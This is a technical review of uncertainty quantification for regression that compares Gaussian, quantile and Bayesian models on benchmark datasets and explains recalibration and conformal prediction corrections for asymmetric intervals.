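*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression*, by researchers at Google, compares 16 methods on three datasets. Two of these, WeChat and KuaiRec, record how long people watched short videos relative to the videos' length. On WeChat, these ratios cluster sharply around 0 and 1, since people tend to skip a video or watch it to the end. On KuaiRec, they have a long tail and a spike at the highest value. The third dataset, from Uber, has two smooth peaks, which the researchers attribute to different traffic conditions.

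These descriptions apply to outcomes pooled over all inputs. The noise at a particular input may look different, because a viewer's history and the choice of video could partly predict which peak an outcome will fall in.

The researchers measured calibration by dividing the range of outcomes into ten equal buckets. For each test case, they took the bucket to which the model gave the highest probability and checked whether the outcome fell there. If a model gives its top bucket a probability of about 40% in some group of cases, that bucket should contain the outcome in about 40% of them. With the test cases sorted into ten groups $I_m$ by this probability, the calibration error is

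$$\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|I_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct in }I_m-\text{mean probability in }I_m\big| .$$

An error of 0.01 is an average gap of one percentage point.

This measure can miss errors in how a model divides probability between the two tails. Suppose a model gives its most probable bucket 40% and divides the other 60% equally between higher and lower values. If that bucket contains 40% of outcomes but all the rest are higher, the measured error is still zero.

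The measure also penalises a Gaussian for probability outside the possible range. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.75 puts a quarter of its probability below zero, where there is no bucket. The paper's formula doesn't redistribute that probability, so the ten buckets add up to less than 100%. This is a fault in the prediction, but cutting the curve off at zero would fix it without changing the training.

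The table shows average errors over five runs. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is a Gaussian model designed to detect inputs far from its training data. The histogram model predicts a probability for each of 40 narrow ranges.

| Method | WeChat | KuaiRec | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | 0.0264 | 0.0291 | 0.0848 |
| Evidential regression | 0.0263 | 0.0231 | 0.1196 |
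| Gaussian ensemble | 0.0300 | 0.0285 | 0.0903 |
| SNGP | 0.0302 | 0.0497 | 0.0341 |
| Mixture density network | 0.0070 | 0.0136 | 0.1181 |
| Histogram model | 0.0126 | 0.0237 | 0.0804 |
| Plain quantile regression | 0.0066 | 0.0136 | 0.0370 |
| Bayesian quantile model | 0.0067 | 0.0122 | 0.0080 |

On every dataset, plain quantile regression had a lower error than the Gaussian model, evidential regression and the Gaussian ensemble, and the differences were much larger than the variation between runs. Averaging five Gaussian networks didn't help, as one would expect if they all learn similar single-peaked curves.

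The paper gives little detail about the ensemble's training. The ensemble's members were probably Gaussian models, because its NLL was close to the single Gaussian model's on all three datasets (2.15 and 2.17 on WeChat, for instance). However, one table labels the ensemble "MSE", for mean squared error, which could mean that its members predicted no variance.

### How much of the gap comes from shape

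The results on KuaiRec are the clearest evidence that the Gaussian shape causes the miscalibration. The Gaussian model and plain quantile regression predicted the mean about equally well, with root mean squared errors of 0.446 and 0.444, but the Gaussian model's calibration error was twice as high. An inaccurate mean can't explain that difference, although an inaccurate variance could.

On WeChat, the Gaussian model also predicted the mean poorly. Its root mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 0.76 for quantile regression, and varied widely between runs. In theory, a Gaussian model learns the true mean whatever the noise, so this suggests a training problem. But poor mean predictions can't fully explain the Gaussian model's poor calibration, because evidential regression was no better calibrated even though its error was only 0.78.

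Quantile regression also had a lower CRPS than the Gaussian model on all three datasets, but the gap was much smaller, at about 5% on WeChat, 6% on KuaiRec and 12% on Uber. A small gap in CRPS can accompany a large difference in calibration, as in the earlier exponential example.

For WeChat, the paper also plots the PIT values of the Gaussian model, which form an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The researchers attribute this to the distance between the peaks, which inflates the variance. The plot includes their histogram method but not quantile regression.

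On the Uber data, methods that allow more flexible distributions did not consistently beat Gaussian ones. SNGP, which is still Gaussian, had a slightly lower error than plain quantile regression, though the difference could be due to chance. The histogram model assumes almost nothing about the distribution's shape but did hardly better than the Gaussian model. The mixture density network was among the worst methods on Uber, although it was among the better ones on the two video datasets.

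Short training may be part of the reason. Each network passed through the Uber data only three times, in batches of 2,048. A related experiment in the paper had a full training set of about 120,000 rides. If the main comparison used a similar number, each network had about 180 updates, and the results partly reflect how quickly each method learns.

The researchers had a stake in their own methods doing well, and they chose datasets on which they expected Gaussian models to fail. The paper shows how results vary with the settings of its own methods but lists only one setting for the mixture density network, five components. Settings can change how methods rank. On Uber, the Bayesian quantile model had an NLL of 1.83 with 100 predicted quantiles but 2.26 with 20, which is worse than SNGP's 1.87. This is less of a concern for the comparison between the Gaussian model and plain quantile regression,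 since both were baselines.

### The Bayesian quantile model

The Google researchers add epistemic uncertainty, which an ordinary quantile network lacks, at little cost by treating only the last layer as uncertain. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the earlier layers compute from an input. The last layer multiplies them by weights $w$ to give a predicted quantile. In the Bayesian version, these weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, so the predicted quantile is Gaussian too, with mean and variance

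$$m(x)=\bar w^\top\phi(x),\qquad s^2(x)=\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x).$$

Features much larger than those in the training data produce a large $s^2$, which signals an unfamiliar input.

Training minimises the average pinball loss over all the values that the quantile could take. With $d=y-m(x)$, this average has an exact formula,

$$E[\rho_\tau]=d\,\big(\tau-1+\Phi(d/s)\big)+s\,\varphi(d/s),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative curve and density of the standard normal distribution. As $s$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary pinball loss. Uncertainty about the quantile can only raise the average loss, so minimising it alone would drive $s$ to zero. A second term prevents this by penalising weight distributions that are far from a fixed starting distribution.

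For a single input with unlimited data and a fixed $s$, setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero shows that the model learns the $\tau$ quantile of the sum of the outcome and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. If the outcome is itself Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, $s=0.3$ moves the 95% quantile from 1.64 to 1.72. The model therefore widens its intervals slightly where the weights remain uncertain. With more data, $s$ shrinks and the quantiles approach the true ones.

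The paper notes that on inputs unlike the training data, the predicted quantiles $m(x)$ don't spread out as $s$ grows. The extra uncertainty appears only in a distribution averaged over the possible weights, so a user who takes an interval from the 5% and 95% quantiles would miss most of the protection it gives on these inputs.

The Bayesian model's calibration error on the Uber data was 0.0080, less than a quarter of plain quantile regression's. Adding epistemic uncertainty to quantile regression in other ways helped little, so epistemic uncertainty may not explain the difference.

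| Calibration error on Uber | Quantile model | Histogram model |
|---|---|---|
| No epistemic uncertainty | 0.0370 | 0.0804 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0357 | 0.0719 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.0393 | 0.0506 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.0080 | 0.0072 |

The Bayesian models also used a distance-aware network, which limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs and passes the raw inputs to the last layer. The paper's description of the set-up mentions this network for SNGP and the Bayesian models but not for the plain models. If the plain models lacked it on the Uber data, this difference may account for much of the improvement.

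On KuaiRec, the paper compares the two quantile models using the same network. The Bayesian layer lowered the error only slightly, from 0.0136 to 0.0122, and raised it from 0.0142 to 0.0169 when the researchers left out the raw inputs. On WeChat, the layer made no difference to calibration, although epistemic uncertainty was highest for users with fewer than 20 recorded interactions, as it should be.

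### Blood pressure from a pulse sensor

The Gaussian approach did much better in a medical comparison. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate the blood pressure of surgical patients from ten-second recordings of an optical pulse sensor. Readings from inside an artery provided the true values. They trained each method on more than 400,000 recordings, using two network designs, AlexNet and the larger ResNet. They ran one version of the test on patients who also appeared in the training data and another on new patients.

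The intervals for systolic pressure in the table had a target coverage of 95.4%, the probability that a Gaussian variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean. The percentages come from the ratios of actual to stated coverage reported in the paper.

| Patients and network | Gaussian model | Deep ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients, AlexNet | 93.4% | 95.6% | 93.5% |
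| Same patients, ResNet | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| New patients, AlexNet | 96.4% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| New patients, ResNet | 94.1% | 95.9% | 94.8% |

The deep ensemble was closest to the target every time, and the Gaussian model and quantile regression were within two percentage points of each other. The order was different in other comparisons. For diastolic pressure in new patients, quantile regression was closest with both networks. At a target of 68.3%, the ResNet ensemble covered 75.6% of systolic readings from familiar patients, a larger error than either other method made.

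The coverage figures compare the intervals fairly, but some other scores in the study put quantile regression at a disadvantage. To calculate CRPS and several other measures, Bench and colleagues converted each quantile interval into a Gaussian centred on its midpoint. This discards the asymmetry that quantile regression can learn. For exponential noise with mean 1, the correct 95.4% interval runs from 0.02 to 3.78. The converted Gaussian would have a mean of 1.90, almost twice the true mean, even though both quantiles are correct. Bench and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian assumption fails for large errors, because the converted intervals underestimated the uncertainty there.

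The study therefore can't rule out an advantage for quantile regression in the tails. The coverage figures also combine readings above and below the interval, which have different consequences for a patient. The results do show that Gaussian models, especially in an ensemble, can achieve good overall coverage on a difficult medical task.

The 57,600 recordings in the test on new patients came from only 144 people, which limits the precision of these comparisons. The standard error of a coverage of 95.4% would be about 0.1 percentage points if the recordings were independent, and 1.7 points if the intervals covered either all or none of each patient's recordings. The actual standard error is probably between these two values. Differences between methods are more precise because every method was tested on the same patients, but a gap of one point could still be due to chance.

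### A quantile network that failed

Kucharski, Gąska and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, used quantile networks to predict the roughness and roundness of machined parts and reference standards. The 90% intervals covered 98% of outcomes for average roughness, 30% for peak-to-valley height and 15% for roundness.

The quantile network evidently put its intervals for peak-to-valley height in the wrong place. Their main problem can't be that they were too narrow, because they were 3.7 micrometres wide on average, while intervals from a conformal adjustment covered 90% of outcomes with a width of 3.1 micrometres.

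The quantile network's pinball loss suggests that it was poorly trained. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict a single value for the height, and its mean absolute error was 0.93 micrometres. If the quantile network had predicted that same value at every quantile level, its average pinball loss would have been 0.46, half the absolute error, because the levels are symmetric around 50%. Its actual loss was 2.50, more than five times as high, so its results are weak evidence against training with pinball loss.

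The roundness result may have a simpler cause. Most of the data came from instruments that measure roughness, and the paper's example rows for those instruments list roundness as zero. If most outcomes were exactly zero, intervals that started even slightly above zero would miss them, and coverage could be very low even though the prediction errors were small.

These failures are unusually severe. In the 12-dataset benchmark by Pouplin and colleagues, quantile regression met its coverage target every time. The failures are still a good reason to check a quantile network's coverage on held-out data before using it. Kucharski and colleagues also trained a Gaussian network but don't report its coverage, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have done better than the quantile network.

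### A Gaussian model on a log scale

Sometimes a transformation makes skewed outcomes close enough to Gaussian that they don't require a different kind of model. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, predicted forest biomass per hectare from satellite data. They took the logarithm of the outcome and trained a network with a Gaussian output on that scale.

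The resulting intervals are symmetric on the log scale but not in tonnes. For example, a prediction with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scaled log that the researchers used converts back to a median of 69 tonnes per hectare. Its 95.4% interval runs from 23 to 200, which is 46 tonnes below the median and 131 above. As with quantiles, converting the interval back doesn't change its coverage.

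The network was a neural process, which uses biomass measured at nearby locations. Young and Keshav compared it with quantile regression using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table shows coverage on the log scale, averaged over several runs.

| Region | Gaussian, target 68.3% | Quantile, target 68.3% | Gaussian, target 95.4% | Quantile, target 95.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaviare, Colombia | 79.1% | 65.2% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
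| Maine, USA | 75.0% | 58.9% | 95.4% | 89.1% |
| South Tyrol, Italy | 69.6% | 57.8% | 94.5% | 88.6% |
| Hokkaido, Japan | 86.0% | 56.1% | 97.2% | 85.4% |
| Tolima, Colombia | 70.8% | 56.7% | 93.0% | 87.8% |

The Gaussian network's coverage was closer than quantile regression's to the 95.4% target in all five regions, and to the 68.3% target in three. In the other two, Guaviare and Hokkaido, its 68.3% intervals were so wide that quantile regression came closer. The Gaussian network usually covered too many outcomes. Quantile regression always covered too few, as flexible quantile models tend to do on new data.

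The comparison at 95.4% is a flawed test of quantile regression because XGBoost apparently learned only the quantiles corresponding to plus or minus one standard deviation, and the wider intervals assumed a Gaussian shape. XGBoost also received the coordinates of each location but not the surrounding measurements, which the neural process had. The study is therefore better evidence for transforming the outcome and using nearby data than for Gaussian models in general.

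Young and Keshav also checked the two tails, which is rare. For one run in Guaviare, they divided the errors by the predicted standard deviation and plotted them against the values expected under a Gaussian. Very low outcomes were somewhat more common than predicted, and very high ones somewhat rarer. Only the outermost 2% to 3% of cases departed from the Gaussian, so the logarithm had removed most of the skew in that run.

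### Older benchmarks and forecasting models

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested Gaussian models, Gaussian ensembles and quantile regression on eight image datasets, after adjusting all the intervals on held-out data. Coverage was close to its target when the test data resembled the training data. When the data differed, for example because the images came from another place, intervals from every method often contained far too few of the true values. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) covered 57 tabular datasets and found that neural networks were often miscalibrated without further correction.

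Developers of recent forecasting models have mostly moved away from the single Gaussian. These models train on a large collection of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. Amazon's Chronos-2, Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 and NXAI's TiRex output quantiles, although the first version of Moirai predicted a mixture of parametric distributions. Datadog's Toto outputs a mixture of Student-t distributions, which can have long tails, skew and several peaks.

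The quantile levels a model predicts limit what its forecasts can be used for. TiRex predicts nine levels from 10% to 90%, so its widest central interval has a stated coverage of 80%. Someone planning around a 5% chance of a shortage would have to extrapolate. Chronos-2 predicts levels from 1% to 99%.

Rankings of these models are poor evidence about which output is better calibrated, because the models also differ in their architecture and training data.

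### Rankings that change between runs

Most networks start from random weights, so training the same model twice gives different results. On Uber, plain quantile regression had an average NLL of 2.37 over five runs (standard deviation 0.43), and the Gaussian model averaged 2.68 (standard deviation 0.35). The gap of 0.30 is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so another five runs could well reverse the order. The gap in calibration error between the two models was more than nine times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to random variation between runs.

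Instability can also be worse for one measure than for another. On the Hokkaido data, Young and Keshav divided each of XGBoost's errors by the predicted standard deviation. The spread of the results should be 1, but it averaged 7.69 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 11.49 across runs. Four runs with a spread of 2 to 3 and one near 28 would produce these figures. Coverage at the 68.3% target was much steadier, averaging 56.1% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A few cases with tiny predicted standard deviations can greatly inflate the spread, but each counts as only one miss when measuring coverage.

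The random seed probably also changed which areas were in the test set, because even a simple method that averages nearby measurements, with no random training, gave different results in each run. The spread therefore reflects differences between forests as well as unstable training. Studies that repeat the training on one fixed split would leave out the uncertainty due to differences between forests.

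Calibration also depends on the model's settings. In Guaviare, XGBoost models with similar accuracy had error spreads from 1.1 to 2.0, where 1 is ideal. Choosing settings by accuracy alone would have produced overconfident intervals, because the most accurate model had a spread of 1.44 and its stated uncertainty was much too low. A model with very shallow trees had a spread of 1.04 but was less accurate.

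### What real data cannot reveal

The true distribution behind real data is unknown, so skewed noise is hard to distinguish from a wrong predicted mean. In the KuaiRec comparison, two methods predicted the mean equally well on average, which suggests that a wrong mean is less likely. There could still be errors that cancel between groups of users.

In *Unlocking photodetection for quantum sensing with Bayesian likelihood-free methods and deep learning*, Molenda, Clark and colleagues (2026) simulated the light from an atom with two energy levels and trained networks to infer the settings of the laser driving it. For this system they could calculate the true size of the estimation error. A network with a Gaussian output predicted it well, and so did one that assigned probabilities to a grid of possible values without assuming a shape for the distribution. Predicting the size of the error doesn't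 show that the Gaussian shape was right. With real measurements, even this check would require knowing the true settings.

With real data, analysts can still group cases with similar predicted means and count how many outcomes fall above and below the intervals in each group. For the video data, these counts could show whether Gaussian intervals miss mainly on one side for videos people usually skip and on the other side for videos they usually finish.

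## Experiments on correcting intervals after training

If a trained Gaussian model's intervals cover the wrong share of outcomes, an analyst can often keep the model and use held-out data to adjust the intervals. Even a simple adjustment can correct the total coverage, but balancing the misses above and below the interval requires adjusting its two ends differently. If the direction of the skew varies with the input, the analyst also has to know which cases are skewed in which direction.

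### Multiplying the variance by a constant

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted variance by the same number $s^2$. The value that minimises the NLL on $m$ held-out cases is

$$s^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i))^2}{\hat\sigma^2(x_i)} .$$

This helps when a network has overfitted and its variances are too small, but it doesn't correct for the shape of the noise. If the noise is exponential and the model has already learned the right mean and variance, $s$ is 1 and the intervals don't change.

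The analyst can instead choose $s$ so that the intervals have the right coverage at one stated level. For exponential noise with mean 1, this gives the following results.

| Stated level | Required $s$ | Outcomes below | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 30.5% | 19.5% |
| 80% | 0.73 | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.02 | 0% | 5% |
| 99% | 1.40 | 0% | 1% |

No single constant corrects the interval at every level. The uncorrected 90% interval covers more than 90% of outcomes, so the correction narrows it, and the share of outcomes above it rises from 7.1% to 10%. A dispatcher who plans around the upper limit would therefore be worse off after the correction.

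### Recalibrating the predicted probabilities

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct the probabilities instead of the width. They compute the PIT value $\hat F(y_i\mid x_i)$ of each held-out outcome and use these values to estimate

$$R(p)=P\big(\hat F(Y\mid X)\le p\big),$$

the share of outcomes that really fall below the model's $p$ quantile, usually by fitting a rising step function. The corrected distribution is $R(\hat F(y\mid x))$.

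Under exponential noise, only 92.9% of outcomes are below the Gaussian 95% quantile, so $R(0.95)=0.929$. The real 95% quantile is 3.00, which is the Gaussian 97.7% quantile. The real 5% quantile is 0.05, which is the Gaussian 17.1% quantile. The corrected 90% interval therefore runs from 0.05 to 3.00, with 5% of outcomes on each side.

This works whenever the noise has the same shape at every input. Suppose $Y=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\varepsilon$, the model has learned $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\varepsilon$ has the cumulative distribution $G$. Then $R(p)=G(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, and

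$$R(\hat F(y\mid x))=G\!\left(\frac{y-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

which is the true distribution everywhere. The shape could even have two peaks. In the two-branch data of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, nearly every outcome is about one standard deviation above or below the mean, so recalibration should recover both branches at most inputs without any retraining.

The method fails if the shape of the noise changes between inputs. In the earlier pooling example, half the inputs have exponential noise and the other half have its mirror image. The method uses one function $R$ for all inputs, so it averages the two shapes into a symmetric one. The table shows 90% intervals at an input with right-skewed noise.

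| Correction | All inputs skewed right | Below, above | Half skewed left | Below, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.64 to 2.64 | 0%, 7.1% | −0.64 to 2.64 | 0%, 7.1% |
| Scaled variance | −0.30 to 2.30 | 0%, 10% | −0.30 to 2.30 | 0%, 10% |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.05 to 3.00 | 5%, 5% | −0.30 to 2.30 | 0%, 10% |

With opposite skews, recalibration does no better than scaling the variance, and it again makes the upper limit less safe. Over the whole dataset, exactly 5% of outcomes fall outside the interval on each side, so the intervals would pass the usual checks. Kuleshov and colleagues prove that their method gives calibrated forecasts with enough data, but their definition of calibration averages over inputs, so even the climatological forecaster would satisfy it.

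Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on eight public datasets with 194 to 8,192 cases. They measured error as the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For Bayesian neural networks, recalibration lowered this error on every dataset, from about 0.125 to 0.03 on average. For Bayesian linear regression, it lowered the error on six datasets and raised it slightly on two. Deep ensembles also averaged about 0.125, but they weren't recalibrated, so these figures don't show how good a corrected ensemble would be. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) applied the method to ensembles but evaluated them by average error and pinball loss, neither of which counts the misses on each side of an interval.

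### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration is only guaranteed to work in the limit of unlimited data. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any number of cases. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which has five steps for a target coverage of $1-\alpha$:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of $m$ cases.
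2. Fit any regression model $\hat\mu$ to the training set.
3. Compute the absolute residual $|y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)|$ for each calibration case.
4. Sort these residuals and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$, rounded up. Call it $Q$.
5. For a new case, report the interval $\hat\mu(x)\pm Q$.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, $Q$ is the 90th smallest residual. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its unknown residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the outcome inside the interval. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise or the accuracy of the model. If no two residuals are equal, coverage also can't exceed $1-\alpha+1/(m+1)$.

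This assumes that the cases, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but most time series are not, and neither are ambulance trips from before and after a bridge closes.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage from a single set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

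Because $Q$ is the same for every input, these intervals all have the same width. An easy improvement with a Gaussian model is to divide each residual by the predicted standard deviation. The interval becomes $\hat\mu(x)\pm Q\,\hat\sigma(x)$, so this method is variance scaling with a coverage guarantee.

It has the same weakness. An absolute residual measures the distance between the outcome and the prediction but not the direction, so the interval has to be symmetric around the prediction. For the exponential noise, a large calibration set again gives the interval −0.30 to 2.30, with 90% coverage and every miss above the interval.

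### A separate correction for each tail

Keeping the sign of the residuals solves this if the skew is the same everywhere. For each calibration case, compute $(\hat\mu-y)/\hat\sigma$ for the lower limit and $(y-\hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$ for the upper one. Let $Q_L$ and $Q_U$ be the values at position $(1-\alpha/2)(m+1)$ in each sorted list, rounded up. The interval is

$$\big[\hat\mu(x)-Q_L\,\hat\sigma(x),\;\;\hat\mu(x)+Q_U\,\hat\sigma(x)\big].$$

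The ranking argument now applies to each limit separately, so each side has a miss rate of at most $\alpha/2$. One can also divide $\alpha$ unequally, for example to allow only 1% of outcomes above the upper limit. For the exponential noise, a Gaussian model with $Q_L = 0.95$ and $Q_U = 2.00$ is enough to give the correct interval of 0.05 to 3.00.

Calibrating each tail separately requires more data. A 90% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases instead of 9, and a 99% interval needs at least 199 instead of 99. With only 19 or 199 cases, respectively, each limit depends on the single most extreme residual on its side.

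*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* tested the idea on noise with a long left tail, using 3,000 outcomes in each of 500 simulations. The target was for 5% of outcomes to fall outside the interval on each side.

| Method | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian interval, no correction | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.02 |
| Conformal, absolute residuals | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.29 |
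| Conformal, signed residuals | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.63 |

The ordinary conformal correction brought total coverage close to 90% but made the lower tail worse, as in the exponential example. The signed version fixed both tails, and its intervals were still narrower than the uncorrected ones.

The signed intervals were 15% wider than those from absolute residuals. Skewed noise is a likelier reason than the one the paper gives. Equal tails require a wider interval under skewed noise, about 13% wider in the exponential example, whereas separate tails added only 0.5% to the width when the simulated noise was Gaussian. The paper links the extra width to its upper bound on total coverage, which is looser for separate tails. But an outcome can't be both below and above an interval, so unless the limits cross, total coverage can exceed its target by at most $2/(m+1)$.

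The corrected intervals depended heavily on whether the one-sided score kept its sign. One version of the score is the distance from the limit for a miss and zero otherwise, so the correction can push a limit outwards but never pull it in. Applied to the quantiles of the Gaussian model, this version left no outcomes above the interval and raised its width to 3.36, compared with 2.74 with the signed score.

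For time series, where exchangeability fails, the paper adjusts the allowed miss rate $a$ as outcomes arrive, separately for each tail:

$$a_{i+1}=a_i+\gamma\,(\alpha_{\text{tail}}-\text{miss}_i),$$

where $\text{miss}_i$ is 1 after a miss on that side and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $a$, which moves the next limit outwards. This controls only the long-run share of misses, but it does so without exchangeability. On strongly correlated simulated data with a long left tail, it produced 4.9% of misses on each side, while the two-sided version had 9.9% below and almost none above. On daily returns from three exchange-traded funds, losses exceeded the lower limit too often both for a standard volatility model and for two-sided conformal intervals. Separate tails came closest to the target.

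These corrections do not help when the direction of skew varies across inputs. In the example whose two halves are skewed in opposite directions, $Q_L$ and $Q_U$ are both 1.30, and the right-skewed half again has 10% of outcomes above the interval and none below. The guarantee for each tail holds only on average over all inputs.

### Conformalized quantile regression

A quantile model can already place its limits unevenly and differently at each input. What it lacks is reliable coverage on new data. Romano and colleagues add it with conformalized quantile regression (CQR). They train a model to predict a lower and an upper quantile and compute a score for each calibration case:

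$$E_i=\max\{\hat q_{lo}(x_i)-y_i,\;y_i-\hat q_{hi}(x_i)\}.$$

For an outcome outside the interval, $E_i$ is the distance to the nearer end. For one inside, it is the same distance with a minus sign. If $Q$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$, rounded up, the corrected interval is

$$[\hat q_{lo}(x)-Q,\;\hat q_{hi}(x)+Q].$$

If the original intervals were too narrow, $Q$ is positive and widens them. If they were too wide, $Q$ is negative and narrows them.

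The resulting interval can be lopsided, but the correction moves both ends by the same distance. If an overfitted network predicts 0.20 to 2.50 for the exponential noise, 18.1% of outcomes fall below the interval and 8.2% above it. The symmetric correction widens the interval to 0.03 to 2.67, which leaves 3.1% below and 6.9% above. Outcomes are dense near the lower end, so a small shift there restores most of the missing coverage, and the upper limit rises by only 0.17.

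Romano and colleagues also give a two-sided form, which uses the lower errors $\hat q_{lo}-y$ and the upper errors $y-\hat q_{hi}$ separately. In this example it restores the interval $[0.05, 3.00]$. It guarantees a maximum miss rate on each side, while the symmetric form guarantees only total coverage. They warn that the stronger guarantee can make the intervals somewhat wider.

CQR's intervals adapt well to changing spread. On simulated data with outliers, 90% intervals from absolute residuals had a width of 2.91, while CQR's averaged 1.99, and both covered about 91% of outcomes. CQR also tended to give shorter intervals than other conformal methods on 11 real datasets. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that its intervals were typically tighter than those from another way of combining conformal prediction with quantile regression.

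Both forms of CQR guarantee marginal coverage but not conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable to some extent, because a method that guaranteed coverage at every input, for any distribution, would have to produce infinitely wide intervals. Any accuracy at a particular input comes from the quantile model, since the correction only shifts the model's limits by a constant.

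There is a useful step in between. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, train one model on everybody but compute the correction separately within each known group, such as patients of each sex. The coverage guarantee then holds within every group:

$$P\{Y\in C(X,A)\mid A=a\}\ge1-\alpha .$$

The same approach can correct the Gaussian model's intervals when two halves of the data have opposite skews. If the analyst can tell the halves apart, signed residuals within each half give an interval of 0.05 to 3.00 for one and its mirror image for the other. One way to separate the halves is to group cases by predicted mean, as suggested earlier for bounded scales. The analyst has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration outcomes, and each group needs enough cases of its own.

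### Whether separate tails are worth the extra width

Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about separate corrections. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber compared separate corrections with a single shared one on 12 real datasets, using ten random splits of each (*Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, 2026). They corrected the intervals from CQR and from their own method, which learns how far the interval should extend on each side of a predicted mean. Separate corrections made the intervals longer in 69% of cases, by 1.5% on average and by 8.3% in one of the worst cases. They did not improve local coverage, so Allain and colleagues used the shared correction in the rest of their experiments.

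*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* argues that investors and clinicians often need a coverage guarantee for one particular tail, and that a guarantee for total coverage cannot replace it.

Allain and colleagues want narrow intervals whose limits are right in each region of the inputs, whereas the goal in the other paper is the right share of misses on each side over all cases. Correcting each tail separately still shifts each limit by the same amount at every input, so there is little reason to expect it to improve local coverage. Allain and colleagues also started from intervals that could already be asymmetric, which left less to correct. The simulations in the other paper started from symmetric Gaussian intervals, where there is the most room for improvement.

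The finding of no local gain is also weaker than it looks, because the measure of local coverage may have been too noisy to detect one. Allain and colleagues picked ten test cases at random, took the 100 nearest neighbours of each and recorded the lowest coverage among the ten neighbourhoods, separately for each tail. On average this was 3.2 percentage points from the 95% target with either kind of correction. But the coverage of a correct 95% limit in 100 cases has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the lowest coverage among ten independent groups would typically fall short by three points or more by chance alone. The measure was also not very local on the smaller datasets. Six of the 12 datasets had between 100 and 234 test cases, so a neighbourhood of 100 contained at least two-fifths of the test cases, and in one dataset it contained all of them.

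There is a strong case for correcting each tail separately when a Gaussian model has skewed residuals, because a shared correction can make the more important tail worse. The benefit is smaller for a good quantile model, but a dispatcher would probably still accept intervals 1.5% longer to get a guaranteed limit on late arrivals.

Allain and colleagues caution that residuals can look skewed even when the noise is symmetric. Their method includes a penalty that pulls the two sides of the interval towards equal length, and it sets the penalty's strength from the data. On simulated data with symmetric noise, it often produced fully asymmetric intervals. It did so less often when they doubled the training set from 100 to 200 cases, or when they replaced the fitted mean with the true one. Some of the apparent skew had come from errors in the fitted mean. Correcting each tail separately can compensate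 for a constant error in the mean, but a more accurate mean would be preferable.

### Scaling noise and model uncertainty separately

All the corrections above treat the predicted spread as a single quantity. But a model can overstate the noise and understate its own uncertainty, and then no single factor puts both right. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, a paper they revised in 2026, give each part its own factor. Their interval is

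$$\Big[\hat f-\gamma_1\big(a_{lo}+\lambda e_{lo}\big),\;\;\hat f+\gamma_1\big(a_{hi}+\lambda e_{hi}\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat f$ is a point prediction, $a_{lo}$ and $a_{hi}$ are distances that describe the noise, and $e_{lo}$ and $e_{hi}$ describe the disagreement within an ensemble. All five depend on the input, while $\gamma_1$ and $\lambda$ are the same everywhere.

In the main version, an ensemble supplies $\hat f$ and the epistemic distances. Quantile regression on the residuals $y-\hat f(x)$ supplies the aleatoric distances, measured from the median residual. The method then tries more than 4,000 values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 100. For each value, it finds the smallest $\gamma_1$ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. It then keeps the $\lambda$ with the lowest pinball loss.

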